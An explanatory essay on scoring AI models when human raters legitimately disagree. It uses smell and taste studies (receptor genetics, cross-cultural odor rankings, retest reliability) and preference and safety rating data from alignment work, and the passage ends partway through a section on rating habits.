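# Evaluating AI Models Against Human Judgments That Genuinely Disagree: Lessons from Smell and Taste

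## What does it mean to score a model when people disagree?

Developers commonly evaluate an AI model by comparing its answers with human judgments. They ask people, called raters, to judge a set of items, such as photographs, sentences, foods or another model's replies. From these judgments they derive one answer per item to treat as correct, called the gold label, and they score the model by how closely its answers match the gold labels. This works when nearly everyone would give the same answer, but on some questions people still disagree however carefully they judge.

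*Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules* (Keller and Vosshall, 2016) describes a New York study in which volunteers sniffed 1,000 vials of odorants (molecules that people can smell) over ten clinic visits. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate each vial's strength, its pleasantness and how well each of 20 words, such as "fruit", "burnt" and "garlic", described it. Forty-nine of the volunteers let the DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge, an open contest to predict smell from chemistry, use their ratings. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* (Li, Panwar and colleagues, 2017) reports that 16 of these 49 did not apply the word "garlic" at all to cyclopentanethiol, a molecule that contains sulfur, and 9 gave that word a rating of 100. The other 24 either gave a rating in between or smelled nothing, in which case the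 rating stayed blank.

A model that predicted zero would match a third of the panel but miss nine people by the full length of the scale. A prediction of 100 would match those nine and miss the first group. A number near the middle is a safe choice if large misses are penalized more heavily than small ones, but it describes the 25 people poorly. Scoring a model on this item therefore requires first deciding what counts as a right answer, which the chemistry does not determine.

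### Gold labels and human label variation

Most machine-learning systems rely on a single gold label per item, as Plank (2022) explains in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Dataset builders get that label by aggregation, which means combining many judgments into one by a majority vote, an average or a statistical model. Plank accepts this for questions like "What is the capital of Italy?" or whether a picture contains a bird. It makes much less sense for whether a comment is toxic, where careful people disagree. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for such legitimate differences, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention, and preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views cannot all hold. They probably can all hold for the smell of cyclopentanethiol, where one person smells garlic, another does not, and both may be reporting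 accurately.

People disagree even on questions that logic might be expected to settle. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites a case in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two thought it did, 17 thought the first sentence left the question open, and one saw a contradiction. Using "it follows" as the gold label discards the answers of the 17, who had simply read the link between electronics and technology in general differently.

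*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) applies gold labels to smell as well. Of its 1,010 questions, 350 come from average ratings in the DREAM data. In these, the model must pick the stronger or more pleasant of two molecules, and the right answer is the one with the higher average rating. The two averages must differ by at least 10 points. A volunteer from the original panel who preferred the other molecule would get the question wrong. Makri and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not capture individual and cultural variation, and that accuracy on it means agreement with established labels.

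### Mistakes, unclear questions and lasting differences

Whether a gold label loses information depends on why the raters disagreed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to simple mistakes, ambiguous items and different interpretations.

Mistakes are the easy case in principle. A rater who gets tired, misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button would answer differently another time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. That figure is too high to use as an error rate, because people can also change their answers when an item supports two readings.

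Unclear questions produce a different kind of disagreement. Li and colleagues found that about half of the panel gave 2-acetylpyridine a zero for "warm" while the other half perceived some warmth in it. They suspect the word caused the split, since it is hard to say what a warm smell is. Keller and Vosshall had a similar problem with "musky." Their volunteers used it for unpleasant body odors and gave their highest "musky" rating to isovaleric acid, which experts do not call musky. To a perfumer, the word suggests something sweet, powdery or creamy. Two people could therefore have the same experience and still give opposite ratings. Better wording, or a reference sample to sniff beforehand, should remove some of this disagreement.

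Disagreement about "garlic" is harder to blame on wording. Keller and Vosshall argue that the word calls up a fairly specific smell, unlike "spices" or "chemical". They also give a physical reason for people to differ. People have different sets of working odorant receptors, the proteins that detect smells, so the same vial can smell different to two people. Such differences should recur when the same people judge again. Differences that recur and follow a pattern are systematic disagreement, which better instructions will not remove.

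However, the sliders for words started at zero, and nobody had to move them. One volunteer used 508 descriptors over the 1,000 vials, and another used 9,678. Some of the 16 people who did not apply "garlic" may just have been sparing with words, which is also a lasting difference between people, but in habit rather than smell.

Chew and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. In ordinary machine learning each item *j* has one true answer, μ<sub>j</sub>, and raters report it with error. For questions on which people legitimately differ, they give each person *i* a true answer of their own:

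μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the reading the population shares, and δ<sub>ij</sub> is person i's stable departure from it. Mistakes and ambiguity add further variation. Using a conventional gold label means assuming that every δ<sub>ij</sub> is zero.

They illustrate this with two imaginary raters who judge twice whether a remark is offensive. On "You're being ridiculous", the raters have a lasting difference, as one answers "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times. On "Oh, that's just perfect", both change their answers, because without context the remark could be praise or sarcasm. On "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", one rater answers wrongly once by mistake and later disowns the answer. On "Whatever you say, boss", both raters believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it. This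 disagreement is as steady as the one over "You're being ridiculous", but it comes from an error by that rater's own standard. So a retest, which means asking the same rater to judge the same item again, can show that a disagreement lasts, but it can't rule out that one rater is repeating a mistake. Pleasantness is simpler, because someone who dislikes a smell every time is unlikely to be wrong about disliking it.

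### The two-group panel

In an invented example, one hundred raters sniff an odorant and rate its pleasantness from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The 40 people who answered 1 or 2 form one group, the 60 who answered 4 or 5 form the other, and nobody is indifferent. The table alone cannot show that these groups are lasting. If all 100 people liked the smell on three days out of five and disliked it on the other two, a single day's ratings could look much the same. We assume the split is lasting in the two-group panel, but with real raters someone has to check.

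A model could aim at several targets. The most common is a single combined answer, either the mean (3.3) or the majority verdict (pleasant). It could instead predict the response distribution, the share of raters who gave each answer (here 30, 10, 0, 20 and 40%). It could also predict each person's answer, which requires some information about the person, such as how they rated other smells. A model that answers in prose can include several views in its reply, for example that most people enjoy the smell but a large minority find it unpleasant.

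A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. If it predicts 3.3, it gets the mean exactly right but matches no one's rating on the panel. A model that predicts the whole distribution correctly may still not identify which 40 people would dislike what is in the bottle. The DREAM organizers treated the targets as separate problems. According to *DREAMTools*, a paper on software for scoring such contests, entrants predicted each individual's ratings in one part of the challenge and the group's mean and spread in the other.

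### Why smell and taste make a useful test case

Smell and taste are convenient partly because an experimenter can repeat an item. Someone can smell the same molecule at the same dilution weeks later and may not recognize it, whereas someone who rereads a memorable sentence may just remember their earlier answer. Keller and Vosshall presented 20 of their molecules twice for this reason. They also published every person's ratings alongside the averages, reasoning that what someone smells depends on the person as well as the molecule. Many datasets in other fields contain only the aggregated label, so nobody can check who disagreed.

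It also helps that disagreements about smell have partly biological causes and low moral stakes. An evaluator can therefore work out how to score a divided panel without first deciding whose view deserves more weight, which soon becomes the main question when the subject is hate speech. Preferences in smell also don't mainly reflect culture. *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (2022) found that culture explained only 6% of the variance in how 225 people from nine non-Western cultures ranked odorants by pleasantness.

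*An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, another study of smell, cites findings that one person's ratings of the same smell can vary as much from occasion to occasion as ratings vary between people. It also cites careful experiments that found large, stable differences between individuals. Smell is therefore a fair test of any method that claims to separate variation within a person from stable differences between people.

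Finally, people already score models on these senses, but they disagree about what low agreement between raters implies. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods. Tasting panels run by the nonprofit NECTAR judged, among other things, how closely each food resembled its animal-based counterpart. Agreement between raters was very low. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the panel average is the appropriate target because single raters are so unreliable. Plank argues instead that when raters differ for good reasons, the average hides what the evaluation should measure. The average may well be the right target for a company deciding which vegan sausage to develop, but it would be a bad guide to which sausage a particular customer will enjoy.

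### Where the same problem arises in AI alignment

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, relies heavily on human ratings. Developers mostly treat these ratings like the labels on bird pictures in a dataset, as if each item had one correct answer.

Helpfulness is the quality people most often rate. Raters compare two replies to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer, then train a chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings in two datasets of such comparisons and found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters split between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Zhang and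 colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to taste in style or to vague requests, and a smaller part to errors in the replies that raters missed or weighed differently. They inferred these causes by reading the examples and agreed with one another only moderately, so the shares are rough. Still, preferring the shorter answer does not seem to be a mistake. Xu, Santosh and Plank note that the major public preference datasets nevertheless use one rater per item or collapse several ratings into one label.

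Offensiveness ratings raise the same difficulty with more at stake. *D3CODE* (2024) collected ratings of social media comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries, who also filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence such judgments more than geography or cultural background, so recruiting raters from many countries would not by itself cover the range of views.

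People also disagree about safety. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people from 30 demographic groups how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance. The researchers had deliberately favored images on which trained raters had already split, so agreement on ordinary images is probably higher. Demographic differences were real but modest, so a person's group is a weak guide to what that person will find harmful. A Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

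Expertise does not remove the problem either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Replies about hallucinations and suicide were among those they disagreed on most. For how well a reply respected the boundaries of what an AI should do, one psychiatrist gave a 2 out of 5 to 92% of all the replies, and to 96% of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. The interviews are better evidence of their disagreement than these scores. The stricter psychiatrist reserved high marks for replies that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

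The question was arguably unclear, since the scale evidently left room for both readings. A tighter rubric might have brought the numbers together, but it would have done so by adopting one psychiatrist's standard, which the other would still have thought wrong.

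## How much do people differ in what they smell and taste?

The psychiatrists disagreed because they held the replies to different standards. People who disagree about a smell may also be getting different signals from their noses, and biologists can trace some of these differences to particular genes. Anyone scoring a model needs to know how much genes, experience and culture each contribute to these disagreements, because that determines what information about a person a model would need to predict their answer.

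### From molecule to smell

Smelling begins when a molecule enters the nose and binds to receptors on nerve cells. Each of these cells carries only one type of receptor (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023, *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*). Binding changes the receptor's shape, which makes the cell send a signal towards the brain. One molecule can bind to several types of receptor, and one type can respond to several molecules, so the brain has to recognize a smell from the combination of receptors that respond.

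Humans have 800 to 900 genes for odor receptors, but only about 400 are intact. The intact genes also come in different versions. *From musk to body odor* (Li, Kamarck and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 30% of these versions differ in function between two people. A receptor that responds strongly to a molecule in one person may respond weakly or not at all in another.

People with different receptors can still perceive a smell the same way. Most everyday smells contain dozens of molecules, and each molecule usually binds to more than one receptor, so other receptors can make up for a weak one. Dikeçligil and Gottfried therefore expect that a single gene will rarely have a strong effect on how something smells.

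### One receptor and androstenone

Androstenone, a steroid that the body makes from testosterone, is one of these exceptions. Some people find it sweaty or urine-like, some find it sweet or floral, and others smell nothing. In the New York data behind *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, people's ratings of how strong concentrated androstenone smelled varied more than any other ratings.

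In *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception*, Keller, Zhuang and colleagues traced part of this variation to one receptor. They put the genes for 337 human receptors into laboratory cells and exposed the cells to androstenone. One receptor, OR7D4, responded strongly. They then tested it with 66 odors, and it responded only to androstenone and the chemically similar androstadienone. A common version of the gene, called WM, differs from the usual version, RT, by two amino acids in the protein. Cells with the WM version did not respond to any of the odors.

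The team next sequenced the gene in 412 New Yorkers, who rated the strength and pleasantness of the same 66 odors. Of these, 255 had two RT copies, 100 had one RT and one WM copy, and ten had two WM copies. People with one of each rated the two steroids as weaker than people with two RT copies did, but the two groups' strength ratings for the other 64 odors did not differ significantly. This is probably because each nerve cell carries only one receptor type, so people with one WM copy have about half as many cells with a working OR7D4.

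People with one WM copy also found androstenone more pleasant. From a list of 146 descriptions, they were less likely to choose "sickening" for it and more likely to choose "vanilla". Keller and colleagues suggest that OR7D4 contributes the offensive part of the smell, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about strength. The same people also differed from others in how pleasant they found vanillin, the main smell of vanilla, though to a lesser extent, and they chose two of the descriptions for it more often. OR7D4 does not respond to vanillin, so something else about this group may have affected their answers.

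A rarer version of the gene made cells more sensitive to both steroids. The seven people who carried it alongside an RT copy rated both steroids as stronger and less pleasant than people with two RT copies did. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the theory.

Even so, a DNA test for OR7D4 would not reliably predict who can smell androstenone. Some people with two WM copies could detect it, and some with two RT copies could not. Other receptors presumably respond to it too. *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone* cites estimates that between 1.8% and 75% of people cannot smell it, depending on the test and the definition.

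These differences could also affect what people like to eat, because meat from male pigs naturally contains androstenone. Lunde, Egelandsdal and colleagues (2012) studied the gene for this reason in *Genetic Variation of an Odorant Receptor OR7D4 and Sensory Perception*, and again found that people with two RT copies were more sensitive to androstenone than carriers of WM.

### How much do single genes explain?

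Trimmer, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic variation across the human olfactory receptor repertoire alters odor perception*, looked for similar effects across the whole receptor family. They sequenced the receptor genes of 332 people and compared them with 276 measures of their sense of smell. Almost all were ratings of the strength and pleasantness of 68 odorants, each at two concentrations. The rest were the lowest concentrations of three odorants that each person could detect, and general smelling ability.

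Variation in a single receptor was often associated with a difference in perception. In ten cases, tests on cells confirmed that the receptor's function matched how people perceived the odorant, and in eight of those, people with a weaker receptor perceived a weaker smell. One of the receptors, OR11A1, responds to 2-ethylfenchol, which helps give beets their earthy flavor. *Do You Smell What I Smell?*, a press release from Monell, the research center where some of the team worked, suggests that differences in this receptor may be why some people think beets taste like dirt.

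In the same release, Joel Mainland, one of the researchers, stressed how strongly one altered receptor can affect a person's experience of a smell. But single receptors explain much less of the variation across a group. Trimmer and colleagues had to combine the receptor gene with ancestry, age and gender to explain between 10% and 20% of the variance for 15 of their measures.

Variance is the average squared distance of people's ratings from their mean. If a factor explains 20% of the variance, using it to predict ratings cuts the average squared error by 20%. The typical error falls by only about 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is roughly 0.89. A model given this factor for each rater would do slightly better than one that predicted the average rating for everyone.

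Li, Kamarck and colleagues found effects of a similar size in 1,000 Han Chinese volunteers and about 360 New Yorkers. They discovered new gene variants that affect how strongly people smell Galaxolide, a synthetic musk, and 3M2H, a molecule that smells like underarm sweat.

| Odorant | Receptor gene | Variance in strength explained, Chinese group | Variance in strength explained, New York group |
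|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxolide | OR4D6 | 13% | 8% |
| 3M2H | OR51B2 | 4% | 10% |

People with two copies of the Galaxolide variant rated Galaxolide about a third of the scale lower than people with none. This large effect is compatible with the small percentages in the table because people with the same version of the gene still disagree a great deal. The older finding about OR7D4 and androstenone was also replicated among the Chinese volunteers. The effect was clear when the researchers tested that gene specifically, but too weak to stand out in a search of the whole genome.

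It isn't always clear how a difference in a receptor gene changes what people smell. For 3M2H, people with two copies of the gene version that did not respond in laboratory cells found the smell stronger, the reverse of what happened with androstenone.

Finding more genes would explain only some of the remaining disagreement. Li, Kamarck and colleagues estimated that all genetic differences together account for 33% of the variance in how strong people find Galaxolide and 25% for 3M2H. The rest includes experience, noise in the ratings and other physical differences between noses. One such difference may be the number of nerve cells of each type. *Variation in olfactory neuron repertoires is genetically controlled and environmentally modulated* cites evidence that mice with more cells of a particular type are more sensitive to the matching odor, and a study of 26 people that found that the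 amounts of receptors differed from person to person. Nobody yet knows how much this contributes to human disagreement.

### A bitter taste that divides people

The best-known genetic difference in taste involves a single receptor, TAS2R38, one of about 25 types of bitter receptor in humans. It detects two synthetic chemicals, PTC and PROP. About 75% of people worldwide find these moderately to intensely bitter, according to *A Population-Based Approach to Study the Impact of PROP Perception*, while the other 25% taste little or nothing.

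The gene for this receptor has two common versions, PAV and AVI, which differ in three of the protein's amino acids. According to *Taste Receptors Mediate Sinonasal Immunity and Respiratory Disease*, when PTC reaches a PAV receptor, the cell releases calcium internally and passes on a signal, but an AVI receptor does not start this process. People with two AVI copies are therefore usually non-tasters, while one PAV copy is generally enough to taste the bitterness.

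The gene TAS2R38 predicts fairly well whether someone will taste the bitterness, but much less well how bitter they will say it is. *Rare haplotypes of the gene TAS2R38 confer bitter taste sensitivity in humans* cites research from 2003 in which the two versions accounted for about 85% of the split between tasters and non-tasters. In *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil*, 243 people rated how bitter they found five concentrations of PROP, and the gene explained only about 29% of the variation. Some people with two AVI copies even found high concentrations moderately bitter. A second receptor, TAS2R4, may be part of the reason, as its gene explained a further 7 to 8% of the variation.

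If raters were asked only whether a sample tasted bitter, they would seem to disagree for one clear reason, but if the same people rated bitterness on a finer scale, most of their disagreement would be unexplained.

The gene also somewhat affects which foods people like. *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences* cites a study in which people with two PAV copies liked rocket salad (arugula) less than people with two AVI copies. But most people who dislike a salad have more than one reason, and bitterness can be part of what people like about a food.

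The AVI version is absent from some populations and makes up as much as two-thirds of the copies in others. The WM version of OR7D4 was more common among White than Black participants in New York. Two populations can therefore differ in their average ratings for genetic reasons, so a difference alone is not evidence of a cultural cause.

### Does culture explain the differences?

Many people assume that culture shapes which smells we find pleasant. Swedes, for example, prize fermented herring, whose smell others have called the most repulsive in the world. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Artin Arshamian and colleagues tested this assumption on 225 people who had grown up with very different smells. They included hunter-gatherers from the rainforests of Thailand and Malaysia and the desert coast of Mexico, farming and foraging communities in Malaysia and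 Ecuador, and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand.

Each person smelled ten pens, each containing a different odorant, and lined them up from most to least pleasant. The researchers asked for rankings because some of the groups did not use numerical scales. They had chosen ten odorants that ranged from unpleasant to pleasant from the 476 molecules in Keller and Vosshall's New York data. These included vanillin and isovaleric acid, the molecule that New Yorkers had called "musky".

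We can write the analysis as a formula. If person *i* belongs to culture *c*, the rank they give odorant *j* is

r<sub>ij</sub> = 5.5 + a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>jc</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here 5.5 is the average of the ranks from 1 to 10, a<sub>j</sub> is how far people in general place the odorant from the middle, b<sub>jc</sub> is the further shift typical of the person's culture, and e<sub>ij</sub> is whatever remains. The odorant's identity (a<sub>j</sub>) explained 41% of the variance, culture (b<sub>jc</sub>) explained 6%, and the remainder (e<sub>ij</sub>) was 54%. These add up to 101% because of rounding.

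Even the 6% overstates the role of culture. When the researchers randomly shuffled people between cultures, the shuffled groups still explained 2%, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. To check that their method could detect a large effect, they also simulated a case in which each culture had its own order of preference, and culture explained 41%.

Ten odorants form 45 pairs. The average agreement that Arshamian and colleagues report implies that two people from the same culture put about 30 of these pairs in the same order, and two people from different cultures about 29. Guessing would give 22 or 23. Knowing that two people share a culture therefore barely helps predict whether they will like the same smells.

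Their summary attributes the 54% to "individual variability or personal taste", but their analysis defines it as a mixture of preference and noise. Someone who sniffed the pens again might have ordered them differently, and the 54% includes that inconsistency. Personal taste therefore explains at most 54%, and the methods in the next section are needed to work out how much less. In the formula from Chew and colleagues, a person's stable departure from the shared reading (δ<sub>ij</sub>) would be b<sub>jc</sub> plus an unknown part of e<sub>ij</sub>.

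The Maniq, hunter-gatherers in Thailand, show how hard this remainder is to interpret. They agreed with one another less than any other group and had no distinctive shared preferences among smells. A test with pictures showed that they understood the ranking task, but the researchers suspected that humidity at the site had affected some of the odorants, which could have made the rankings less consistent.

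The choice of odorants also affects the percentages. The ten odorants covered a wider range of pleasantness than 99.8% of random sets of ten from the same collection. That was sensible for testing shared preferences, but it makes the odorant's share of the variance larger than it would be for ten smells of middling pleasantness. On a benchmark full of such smells, a model that predicted the average would probably leave more of the individual differences unexplained.

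Still, the shared part was large enough for a model to learn from one culture and apply to others. Arshamian and colleagues trained a model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules and had it rank the ten odorants from their chemistry. The model's ranking matched a person's ranking better than another individual's from the same culture did. The model had an advantage because it had learned from many people's ratings, whereas one individual's ranking includes that person's quirks and noise. But a gold label for pleasantness from one city evidently carries over to other cultures quite well as an average.

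### Strength, words and habits of rating

Pleasantness is only one aspect of smell. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, had people in 16 regions, from Argentina to Japan, rate odors on 12 scales such as "pleasant", "intense", "edible" and "aromatic". To measure how each person differed from the group on a given scale, they subtracted each odor's overall average rating from the person's own rating, then averaged the differences across all the odors. Someone who found smells stronger than other people did would get a positive score for intensity.

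Region explained 9.6% of the variance in these profiles, compared with 1.1% for age and 0.3% for gender. It explained about twice as much for intensity (17%) as for pleasantness (8%), so people in different regions may disagree more about how strong smells are than about how pleasant they are.

However, people who give high ratings to everything would also get a high intensity score, so some of the difference between regions may come from how people use a scale. Drnovsek and colleagues cite a study in which people in Singapore rated odors as less familiar, less intense and less pleasant than people in Geneva and Liverpool did, even though some of the odors were specific to Singapore. Such a general difference looks at least partly like a difference in rating habits. The nine-culture study avoided this problem by having people rank the odors, since even someone who likes them all has to put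 one last.

Ratings may also differ between regions because a word like "aromatic" does not mean quite the same thing in every language. The researchers therefore calculated a second profile for each person from how similarly they rated each pair of odors, which does not require people to agree on what the words mean. Region explained 8.2% of the variance in these profiles, close to the first result, so differences in vocabulary are probably not the main reason the regions differed. Region also covers more than culture, since people in different places differ in ancestry and in the air they breathe as well as in their customs.

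### Familiarity and food

A long-standing view is that people learn which smells to like. Herz (2025) defends it in *Smell Is Emotion* with an evolutionary argument. Humans live in many habitats, and the same smell may mean food in one and poison in another, so learning what smells mean is safer than being born with fixed reactions. Her best example is methyl salicylate, the smell of wintergreen. Americans know it from gum and candy and rate it as very pleasant. In Britain it is common in toilet cleaners and medical balms, and people there rate it very low.

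This can be true even though culture had a small effect in the nine-culture study. Arshamian and colleagues say that their results do not show whether preferences are innate or learned. People everywhere might learn to dislike the smell of rotting food because it makes people ill everywhere. A small average effect also doesn't rule out sharp cultural differences over a few smells. Herz picked wintergreen because people disagree about it, whereas the ten odorants came from a general collection. An evaluator who tested mostly the smells of candy and cleaning products could find that culture explained far more than 6% of the variation.

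Herz also expects genes and learning to interact. An American who has many receptors for methyl salicylate may find it too strong to enjoy, despite happy memories of candy. Li, Kamarck and colleagues' results fit this idea, because every gene variant that significantly affected how pleasant an odor smelled in their study also affected how strong it smelled.

Names can also change how things smell. Dikeçligil and Gottfried describe a paper bag whose contents smell like fine cheese when labeled "parmigiano reggiano" and become unbearable when labeled "vomit". The pens in the nine-culture study had no such labels. Foods usually come with a name, and what the name brings to mind depends heavily on where someone grew up, so culture could matter more for ratings of named dishes than for ratings of single odorants.

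In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) used smells more closely related to food, such as butter, garlic, banana and fish sauce. They asked 394 people aged 3 to 81 how much they liked each of 11 smells and whether they knew it. The participants were Hadza from Tanzania (some of whom still live by hunting and gathering), Dani farmers from the highlands of Papua, Pakistanis from around Lahore, and Scots from Stirling.

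The four groups put the smells in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders. They differed more in how much they liked particular smells. Fish came last in every group, but its average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 was 48.5 among the Hadza and 14 among the Pakistanis. A benchmark based only on which of two smells people prefer would miss most of this difference.

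People tended to prefer smells they knew, and familiarity explained 13.5% of the variance in liking. Kowal and colleagues did not measure what people ate, and someone who likes a smell may be more willing to say they know it. They also did not check whether participants could identify the smells or had words for them, so the study cannot separate the effect of knowing a food from the effect of being able to name it.

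The spread of ratings was similar in young children, older children, adolescents and adults. If culture gradually shapes people's preferences, its members might be expected to differ more in their ratings as they get older and accumulate experience. The similarity across ages could mean that culture has little influence, or that most of its influence occurs by early childhood. The study also had only a 13% chance of detecting an age effect as small as the one it observed.

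Hadza participants gave the smell of fish an average rating of 48.5 out of 100, even though most of them either liked or disliked it. They could answer only "I don't like it", "not sure" or "I like it", scored as 0, 50 and 100. Given those three values, the published mean and standard deviation imply that about 47% disliked the smell, 44% liked it and 9% were unsure. Kowal and colleagues suggest that people who lived nearer to Lake Eyasi may have eaten more fish, though they call this speculative.

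This real panel looks much like the invented two-group panel, and its raters all come from a single culture, the Hadza. Knowing whether a rater ate fish might have helped a model guess which side they were on, but knowing that they were Hadza would not have.

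## How can lasting disagreement be told apart from noise?

The split over fish among the Hadza may be lasting, or many of them may have been undecided that day. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people again.

### Dividing a rating into parts

Statisticians often treat a rating as a sum. If person *i* rates item *j* on occasion *t*, the rating is

y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ + a<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ijt</sub>

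Here μ is the average of all the ratings, a<sub>j</sub> is how far people in general rate this item above or below that average, and p<sub>i</sub> is how much higher or lower this person rates everything. The person-by-item term, δ<sub>ij</sub>, is again the person's lasting departure on this item. The error, e<sub>ijt</sub>, is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

Suppose pleasantness ratings average 50 out of 100, vanillin averages 75, and one generous rater scores everything 5 points higher than others do. We would expect this rater to give vanillin an 80, but they give it 46. The 34-point gap could come from a lasting dislike of vanilla, a careless movement of the slider, or both. Asking more people would not help, because their answers don't tell us what this rater would say next time. If the same rater gives vanillin a 40 a week later, most of the gap is probably lasting,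 but if they give it an 82, the first rating was probably a slip.

For a whole panel, a researcher can work out how far every rating departs from μ + a<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>i</sub> in each of two sessions, then correlate the two sets of departures. Errors in one session should be unrelated to errors in the other, so only the lasting part makes the two sets resemble each other. The correlation is therefore the lasting share of the departures:

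r = Var(δ) / (Var(δ) + Var(e))

The 54% of variance left unexplained in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* combines lasting taste and noise. It doesn't include differences in how generously people rate odors overall (p<sub>i</sub>), because ranking the odors sets p<sub>i</sub> to zero. If people repeated the rankings and the unexplained parts of their two results had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), about 32 of the 54 percentage points would be lasting taste and 22 would be noise. If the correlation were 0.9, the split would be about 49 and 5.

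A retest can be small because it only has to estimate a correlation. But Chew and colleagues warn that an analysis with few raters or few repeats can easily attribute variation to the wrong term.

### What retests of smell have found

*An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* reports the longest retest here. On each of four visits, 56 New Yorkers rated the strength and pleasantness of 15 samples twice, about half an hour apart. The second visit came a week after the first, the third an average of 519 days later, and the fourth a week after that. A person's ratings of a given sample were as similar when made more than a year apart as when made half an hour apart.

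The researchers conclude that a person's ratings vary mainly from sniff to sniff, perhaps because attention wanders, rather than because of slower changes such as hormones or colds. Evaluators can therefore apparently learn as much from a retest after half an hour as from one after a year. The finding also suggests that people's lasting tastes barely changed over the year. Memory is unlikely to explain the consistency, because participants rated 159 samples at each visit.

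The same study lets us separate lasting disagreement about strength from noise. The median correlation between a person's ratings from the first two visits was 0.66, but between two different people's ratings it was only 0.36. Two people's ratings share only the item term, while one person's two sets of ratings also share that person's lasting departures. The item would therefore account for about 36% of the variance, lasting disagreement for the 30% between the two correlations, and noise for the remaining 34%. General generosity does not affect these figures, because adding 5 points to all of someone's ratings does not change a correlation.

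This calculation is rough because it uses medians of rank correlations. If the researchers averaged each person's two visits before comparing people, as they did for most of their analysis, lasting disagreement would account for about 36% of the variance and the item for 30%. Either way, about half of the disagreement over how strong a sample smells would recur.

People agreed much more about pleasantness, with a median correlation of 0.68 between two people, and each person's own ratings of it were also more consistent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that retest results for one question apply to another.

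In *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors*, Bierling, Croy and colleagues (2025) had 60 people in Germany rate six odorants on eight scales twice, about a week apart. The table gives the correlations between the two sessions for three of the scales.

| Odorant | Pleasant | Intense | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzyl acetate | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 4-Decanolide | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
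| Maltol | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Allyl caproate | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Carvone | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| p-Tolyl acetate | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| All six together | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The overall correlation in the bottom row is the wrong one for studying disagreement. Bierling and colleagues deliberately included the most and least pleasant odorants from their main study, and nearly everyone could be expected to prefer maltol to p-tolyl acetate in both weeks. That shared preference raises the overall correlation even if people have no lasting tastes of their own. The rows for single odorants compare people with one another, and their correlations for pleasantness range from 0.51 to 0.74.

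If those figures applied to the nine cultures, between 28 and 40 of the 54 points would be stable taste. They probably don't apply exactly, because the Germans used sliders. Someone who tends to give high ratings would do so in both weeks, which would raise the correlation. This cannot happen with rankings.

"Warm" had some of the lowest correlations. This fits the suspicion of Li and colleagues that the word itself is unclear.

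A retest also depends on the item staying the same. When Keller and Vosshall presented 20 of their molecules twice, ratings of three at high concentration differed substantially between presentations, and the researchers do not know why. Individual lapses would mostly cancel out in an average over 55 people, so the samples may have differed. Bierling and colleagues found that two of their chemicals reacted with the plastic containers, which some participants then could not open.

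Researchers also tend to remove inconsistent participants before analyzing their data. Keller and Vosshall excluded the six people whose strength ratings were least repeatable, because they might have had a poor sense of smell or not been trying. This is sensible if the aim is to learn how molecules smell, but it makes the remaining panel look more consistent than the public would be.

### When people differ in words but not in smell

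A disagreement that survives a retest may still have little to do with what people smell. In Keller and Vosshall's study, one participant applied the word "fish" to 505 of the 1,000 samples, three never used it, and the median was 21 samples. Another participant called 80 samples "chemical", while someone else used that word for 798.

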